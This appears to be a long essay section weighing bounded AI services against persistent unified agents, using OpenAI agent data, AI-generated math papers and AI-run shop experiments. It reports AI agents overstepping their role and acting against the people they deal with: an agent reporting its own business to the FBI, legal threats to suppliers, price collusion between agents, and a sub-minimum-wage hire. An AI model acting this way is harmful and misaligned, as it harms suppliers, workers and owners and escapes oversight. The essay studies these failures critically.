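The success rate falls less with task length than Toby Ord's original formula predicts. Given a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks, the formula predicts about 21% on the longer ones, but OpenAI reports 35%. Some of the difference may come from a risk of failure that falls during a task. A simpler explanation is that researchers hand over a long task only when it looks suitable. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Because the figures measure agents together with the people directing them, better choices by people could explain part of the improvement since March.

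OpenAI also interviewed its researchers, who criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

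This is broadly how Drexler said AI would improve AI, through many bounded research tasks with people choosing among the results. It also suggests that the reply to the tag-team objection was right, because researchers evidently find the agents valuable even though agents fail at more than half of the tasks in both length bands. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median researcher would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. But the people who choose the next step have worked on these models for months or years, so OpenAI's experience can't show what would happen if nobody remembered the project.

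### Four thousand problems

The best result for bounded work in research comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that an internal model had produced a large set of new results on open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 papers in 372 groups. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

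Each of these runs was close to a textbook bounded service, in that it took one problem, returned a proof and stopped. But finding a proof also involves many choices about what to do next. When a lemma fails, for example, the model has to decide whether to repair it, weaken it or try another route. The model evidently makes such choices well enough to settle questions that mathematicians had left open. These papers count against the view that AI models can't follow a long chain of reasoning into unfamiliar territory.

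People made a real contribution, however, by supplying the problems. The model didn't have to decide which questions were interesting or what would count as an answer. An open problem in mathematics usually comes with exact definitions and a clear standard for an answer, and often with a conjecture about which way the answer will go and a literature on what has already failed. Mathematicians have kept working on the problem because they think the answer would be interesting.

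Posing the right problem can be a large part of the work. For most of its history, Fermat's Last Theorem had no promising route to a proof. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that any counterexample would produce an elliptic curve (the curve of a certain kind of cubic equation) that another conjecture ruled out. Ken Ribet proved this connection in 1986, which meant that proving enough of that conjecture would also prove Fermat's theorem. Mathematicians now had a problem they had some hope of solving, and Andrew Wiles solved it after about seven years of work.

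OpenAI also avoided deciding when to drop a line of work, because it tried everything on the list and published what succeeded. The 372 groups it released amount to about 9% of the problems. This approach is fine when a failed attempt uses only computing and a person or a program can recognize a success. A drug company couldn't take 4,000 targets into human trials and keep the 9% that worked.

Even mathematics needs strict checking. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. According to a November post on the Xena blog, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Readers have to look for mistakes in the others themselves. Most research is harder to check, because a reader can't tell from a paper alone whether, for example, a compound will slow lung scarring.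 Scientists who checked the reports of Kosmos, the twelve-hour research system, had to judge them statement by statement.

### Work that software can check and work that it can't

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that agents do much better on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically than on some kinds of open-ended research. Training is probably a large part of the reason. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply where nobody can define success precisely. A good check therefore helps both in training the model and in filtering its output afterwards.

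Epoch's results support the same conclusion, as do complaints from researchers at OpenAI, which has no obvious reason to play down its agents.

The gap in research judgment may not last. In the six-day experiment, AI reviewers repeatedly rejected drafts that human experts also thought were bad. If such reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train models through reinforcement learning, and models might learn research judgment much as they learned to code. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't say whether it would work. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts just as often.

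For now, models' poor judgment is a reason for people to make the open-ended choices. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on AI capability. Neither point shows that services are better than a unified agent. A unified agent built on the same models would have the same poor judgment, with nobody to correct it. If the models' judgment improved, both arrangements would benefit, and companies would have less practical reason to keep people involved.

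### When a leading scientist dies

People who choose the next step well have usually been thinking about the subject for years. Researchers can estimate how much a project loses without such a person by studying cases where one disappeared. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) tracked the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The coauthors' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5% to 8% on average, and it did not recover.

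Unexpected deaths provide a natural experiment because their timing has little to do with how the research was going, whereas a scientist who changes jobs may be leaving a failing project. Sharing a subject with the dead scientist mattered more than sharing a building, so the loss seems to have had more to do with ideas than with friendship or location. Collaborators could still read the scientist's papers, so they must have been getting something from the scientist that the papers didn't contain. This could plausibly have been advice about what to try next.

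The result is weaker evidence for needing one persistent agent than it first appears. When a scientist dies, research loses both their talent and their memory. When an AI session ends, the next session runs on an equally able model, so only the context is lost. Most scientists who die suddenly also leave no handover notes, whereas a scaffold can require an AI to write them every few hours. These differences suggest that replacing a session should disrupt research less than losing a scientist.

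On the other hand, the average fall of 5% to 8% was in the output of surviving collaborators, who remembered the work and carried on with their own careers. The study did not measure what happened to the projects that the dead scientists had led, some of which may have stopped altogether. A project that runs entirely on fresh sessions loses everybody's memory at once, and no study of one death can show the effect of that.

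*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) also found a benefit, this time in whole fields after the death of a star. The star's collaborators published less in the field, but scientists who had never worked with the star published markedly more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star's leadership while the star was alive.

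A lasting mind can therefore keep a field on one course for too long, as the agents in the six-day experiment did with their own papers. The scientists who entered these fields as newcomers had spent years learning something else, but a new session on the same model has the same training as the session it replaces, so it would probably begin with much the same ideas. A company that wanted newcomers would have to look to other developers' models or hire people from another field.

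## Running an organization from day to day

Unlike a research project, a company is supposed to keep going, so it never produces a final result that could pass or fail a check. Much of the work that keeps it going is small and not assigned to anyone in particular. For example, somebody notices that a regular customer has stopped ordering, remembers that the firm promised to pay a supplier early, or explains to the bank why last quarter went badly.

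### Schedules and triggers

Companies already use software to start routine work. A scheduled service runs at a set time, as when a payroll service runs on the 25th of each month. An event-triggered service runs when something happens, such as a customer's email arriving. An AI session can work either way, since it can start, deal with the payroll or the email, and stop.

Bounded services could probably keep promises quite well. If a session agrees in March to buy a supplier's goods in September, it can add the promise to a shared list, and the scaffold can show that list to every session that spends money. This is arguably safer than relying on a manager's memory. But the session has to recognize when it is making a promise, and it could easily miss an informal one, such as "we'll see you right next time" at the end of an email.

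Problems that nobody was assigned to look for are harder to notice, because a trigger covers only events that somebody thought of. A company could run a session every morning to read the previous day's messages, sales and complaints and list anything odd. But somebody would have to sort through a list of mostly false alarms, as with reports of odd laboratory results.

Accountability for results is partly a legal matter. Courts and creditors need someone to hold responsible, and for now that means people or the companies they direct, whether bounded services or a unified agent does the work.

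### Whether everyone needs a manager

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people can found companies and run them for years without help from anything smarter than themselves, and that current AI can't. If people were like current AI systems, he says, they could do narrow parts of this work, but other intelligent beings would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and keep the larger project on track.

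A commenter replied that this is true of most people, since almost every employee has a manager who does that. Byrnes agreed to some extent but said that managers are there partly to motivate people, so having a manager doesn't show that an employee couldn't work without one. He thinks almost everyone can carry out projects well beyond what today's language models can do, and he cited a figure, from a website he didn't vouch for, that half the world's workers are self-employed. Another participant added that a small start-up can run for years without its work going badly wrong, while a group of language models probably couldn't.

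The reply shows that a firm can work when most of its people need managing, but not when everyone does. This is hardly an objection to Drexler's model, in which people are meant to keep the project on track. Byrnes's argument matters more for how much human work the model requires, since people have to steer the business if AI systems can't. Several groups have now tried letting AI systems steer a business.

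### A simulated vending machine

In February 2025 the founders of Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI safety, published *Vending-Bench*, a simulation of a very simple business (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). An AI agent started with $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices, collect the cash and pay a daily fee of $2. It sent a second agent to do the physical jobs, such as filling the machine. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from the price, the weather, the day of the week and the variety on offer.

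Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages and took five to ten hours of real time. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person played once, for five hours.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped | Days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
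| One person | $844 | $844 | Did not stop | Not applicable |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

The best model beat the person on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Most failures began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to restock that morning, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, saw that the $2 fee was still being charged, and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second's notice of legal action over goods that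 had arrived.

Backlund and Petersson tested whether full memory caused the breakdowns. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could save notes elsewhere. If long inputs confused the models, they should have broken down while the memory was filling up. But Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and across the nine models the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory.

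This is decent evidence that the length of the input didn't cause the failures, but weaker evidence that forgetting didn't. The oldest messages start to drop out only once the memory is full, so trouble from lost information would show up after that point, and seven of the nine models did stop selling after it. Still, results were better with a smaller memory, which suggests that forgetting wasn't the main problem either. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its notes every day and never read it again, so even a good handover record wouldn't have helped it.

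These failures seem to favor scheduled sessions over a persistent agent. One agent wrote that its business was dead and then kept reading its own words, much as the agents in the goal-drift experiments copied their earlier behavior. A fresh session the next morning, given only the inbox and the stock list, would probably have found the goods and filled the machine. All the models also did less per day after about day 120, and when the researchers removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini got stuck waiting for the next day. A schedule would at least have triggered a check of the machine each morning. But nobody tested scheduled sessions in this setting, so this is a guess.

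Models have improved a lot since then. Vending-Bench 2 covers a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would end the year with roughly $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version with competing machines, in which Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. That is under a fifth of the human estimate, although the estimate isn't for a market with competitors. The agents could email each other, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

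A simulated company that starts with $1 million and runs for 500 days has been harder still. By July 2026 only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had finished with more than that, and a program following fixed rules beat all three. This gives some support to the idea of running a firm on procedures, though someone had to know which rules to write. *AutoVend* (2026) lists five more tests from the same year in which agents run online shops or a supermarket, and warns that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

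### Anthropic's office shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the experiment to a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff called Claudius, ran it for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices, talked to customers over Slack and kept its own notes. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

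The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Its steepest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also gave employees a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers were employees. When one of them pointed this out, it announced a plan to eliminate discount codes but was offering them again within days.

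The discount codes show what goes wrong when a decision exists only in a conversation. Claudius rightly decided to stop giving discounts, but nothing in the shop's software enforced that decision the next time someone asked for one. Blocking discounts at the checkout would have taken a programmer a few minutes.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced the older model. Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and a stock system that always showed what it had paid for each item. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

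According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Prices and waits increased but became more realistic. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists give an organization a kind of memory.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions, but this was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which lose all the revenue. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had spent the night messaging each other about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects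 that the business made money despite its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

A separate agent that made T-shirts and other branded goods did better, and Anthropic partly credits its clearly separate role. This agrees with the earlier evidence that dividing labor helps when the parts really are separate. Most of what worked in the second phase, such as a narrow role and a compulsory check, is what a designer of bounded services would have suggested. However, Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, so its account doesn't show how much each one contributed.

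People also noticed many of the problems. The agents were about to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. People wrote the new procedures too, after watching what went wrong. The second phase therefore shows that an AI shopkeeper can follow good rules, but it doesn't show that the AI can work out which rules are missing.

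Andon Labs had placed similar machines elsewhere, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven of them in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with just over $14,000 in total sales. Agents made all the business decisions, and Andon Labs charged them a fee for physical help.

### A shop and a café in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, under a three-year lease. It gave Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a corporate card and $100,000, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, the prices and the opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. In Andon Labs' businesses, a lead agent usually directs others that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics (Fortune, 2026). On paper this resembles Drexler's division of work, except that no person chooses the plan.

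Luna had spent about $13,000 by the end of the opening month, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the model, according to a newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The newspaper's reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers.

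In August Luna dismissed a worker for the first time. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged training, but took no further action until Andon Labs asked it to look up its rules and reconsider. It then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone.

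The policy was in Luna's records the whole time. A weekly session comparing the time sheets with the policy would have revealed the problem in the first month, at almost no cost. But somebody has to think to schedule that session, and in this case the lab's question served the same purpose.

Luna also mistook the cover of an electrical fitting on the floor for a loose coaster and asked the staff several times to pick it up. Felix Carson, a clerk at the shop, calls Luna a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility over time off. He also says "It's almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. If he is right, the clerk is the one who notices what needs attention, and the persistent agent is closer to a set of scheduled services than its makers intended.

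A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in mid-April has had more obvious trouble with memory. Its AI manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with about $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within a month it had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. It had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches.

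Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona, the AI running its Stockholm café, ordered 120 eggs though the café had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame". Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the ordering mistakes on Mona's limited context window, from which old orders drop out.

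Checking a list of past orders before each purchase would prevent the mistake with the gloves, but preventing the one with the eggs required someone to notice that the kitchen had no stove. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the model's running costs equalled or exceeded the café's takings.

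Both businesses are weak evidence about what AI can do in general. Plenty of new cafés lose money under human owners, and Andon Labs ran no comparison with a human manager or with separate sessions. It also has reason to choose businesses that make good stories. But in every case, people outside the agent noticed some of the problems, and the agents forgot ordinary things, such as buying gloves, which a persistent agent is supposed to be better at remembering.

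### Handing over the decisions

In section 27 of the 2019 report, Drexler argues that leaders have little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, even when AI decides well. He expects AI to directly control tactical actions that reward speed, such as steering a missile or trading shares in fractions of a second. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and often lack clear criteria. They are also less urgent, so leaders can consider options suggested by AI and make the choice themselves without falling behind.

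An organization can choose its strategy slowly and still act fast. Drexler gives the example of American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades although it provides for immediate retaliation. A leader in a hurry can also glance at the options and choose by instinct. Drexler thinks surprises that demand a superhumanly quick change of strategy will be rare. He expects senior people to keep their authority unless they are forced out, because handing over higher and higher decisions brings more risk for less benefit.

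This is persuasive about whether to open a second shop, but most of what Luna and Mona got wrong was neither tactical nor strategic. Deciding whether to warn a clerk who is late again doesn't require a split-second answer, and canned tomatoes are too minor for a board to discuss. A company on Drexler's model would need written policies for thousands of these mid-level decisions, and people to rewrite the policies that stopped working. Owners may be more tempted to hand over this work than the strategy, simply because it is tedious.

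In a comment on Drexler's 2023 reassessment of the report, one reader objected that an organization with people in the loop takes longer to observe, decide and act. The commenter argued that a rival, especially an army, would gain an edge by automating slightly more, and that this would push everyone towards full automation. The commenter also thought that a single system with all the information could act more consistently on several fronts. Another participant replied that officers would rather have many cheap drones than the cleverest possible robot. Drexler's point about nuclear strategy answers the worry about speed only for events that the planners foresaw.

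Another objection in the same discussion is harder to answer. The commenter argued that an agent that could earn money in a completely open-ended way, with little or no supervision, would be enormously valuable to its owner. The commenter granted that services could do everything the productive economy needs, but said they don't offer this open-ended earning ability to an individual who just wants more dollars. Some of those dollars would come from rent-seeking, which means capturing wealth that others have produced.

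The objection challenges Drexler's reason in section 27 for expecting leaders to keep their authority, which is that an AI system might not share their preferences. An owner who only wants more money gives up very little by leaving the choices to an agent, and can check the result in a bank account. Comparing good options then just wastes time. The owner also doesn't care whether the agent benefits society as a whole, so people may build such agents even if Drexler is right that services could meet every social need.

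In practice the owner probably has other preferences too, such as avoiding legal trouble. The onion contract and the security guard's wage were both illegal, and a price agreement like the one GPT-5.6 Sol proposed would normally be illegal between real American companies. An owner who never checked would learn about these things only after legal trouble had started. Even a greedy owner therefore has some reason to approve large decisions, though less reason to read the small ones.

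There is already visible demand for agents that run businesses. Slashdot reports that in September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets people have persistent agents run a business with access to email, a phone and a bank account. Pion would still be a unified agent even with short sessions, because no person approves its tasks. So far, the financial results of Andon Labs' own shops give people little reason to join the list, but better models could change that quickly.

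### When the chief executive is in hospital

Human companies offer some evidence on how much depends on one person being there every day. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon (2020) used hospital records to find out when the chief executives of Danish companies were away ill, then compared each company's results with and without its chief executive at work. A hospital stay, like a scientist's sudden death, usually has little to do with how the work was going, whereas boards often replace chief executives because the company is in trouble.

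Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital. The effect was larger in growing companies, family-controlled companies, and industries that rely heavily on skilled people. The researchers found no similar effect when other senior executives were in hospital.

This counts in favor of having somebody in continuous charge, but it is less clear that the damage came from losing the chief executive's memory. Other senior executives also know a great deal about the business, and their absence did little harm. The chief executive may matter more because nobody else has the authority to settle things. An AI session has an immediate successor with the same authority, so the company does not have to wait for a decision. The study measures the effect of a chief executive's absence, whereas bounded services would keep the post filled with a series of capable newcomers.

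Companies can also outlast everyone who works for them. Procter & Gamble has sold soap since 1837 and has replaced its entire staff several times. Its charter, contracts, brands, accounts and habits have kept it going, and a series of AI sessions could read most of these.

But Procter & Gamble never replaced everyone on the same day, and its newcomers can ask colleagues which supplier is unreliable or why a product failed. Bounded services would need either written records good enough to replace those colleagues or some people who stay. The clerks in Andon Labs' shops seem to have been those people already, though no one planned it.

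The Danish results also suggest that an absence hurts growing companies more, perhaps because less of their work is routine. Andon Labs' shop and café were new, with no regular customers or established routines, and a new business is probably the hardest kind to run from records. An established bakery with ten years of orders and reliable suppliers would be an easier place to try bounded services. It would also be a fairer test, because its old accounts would show what it earned when people ran it.
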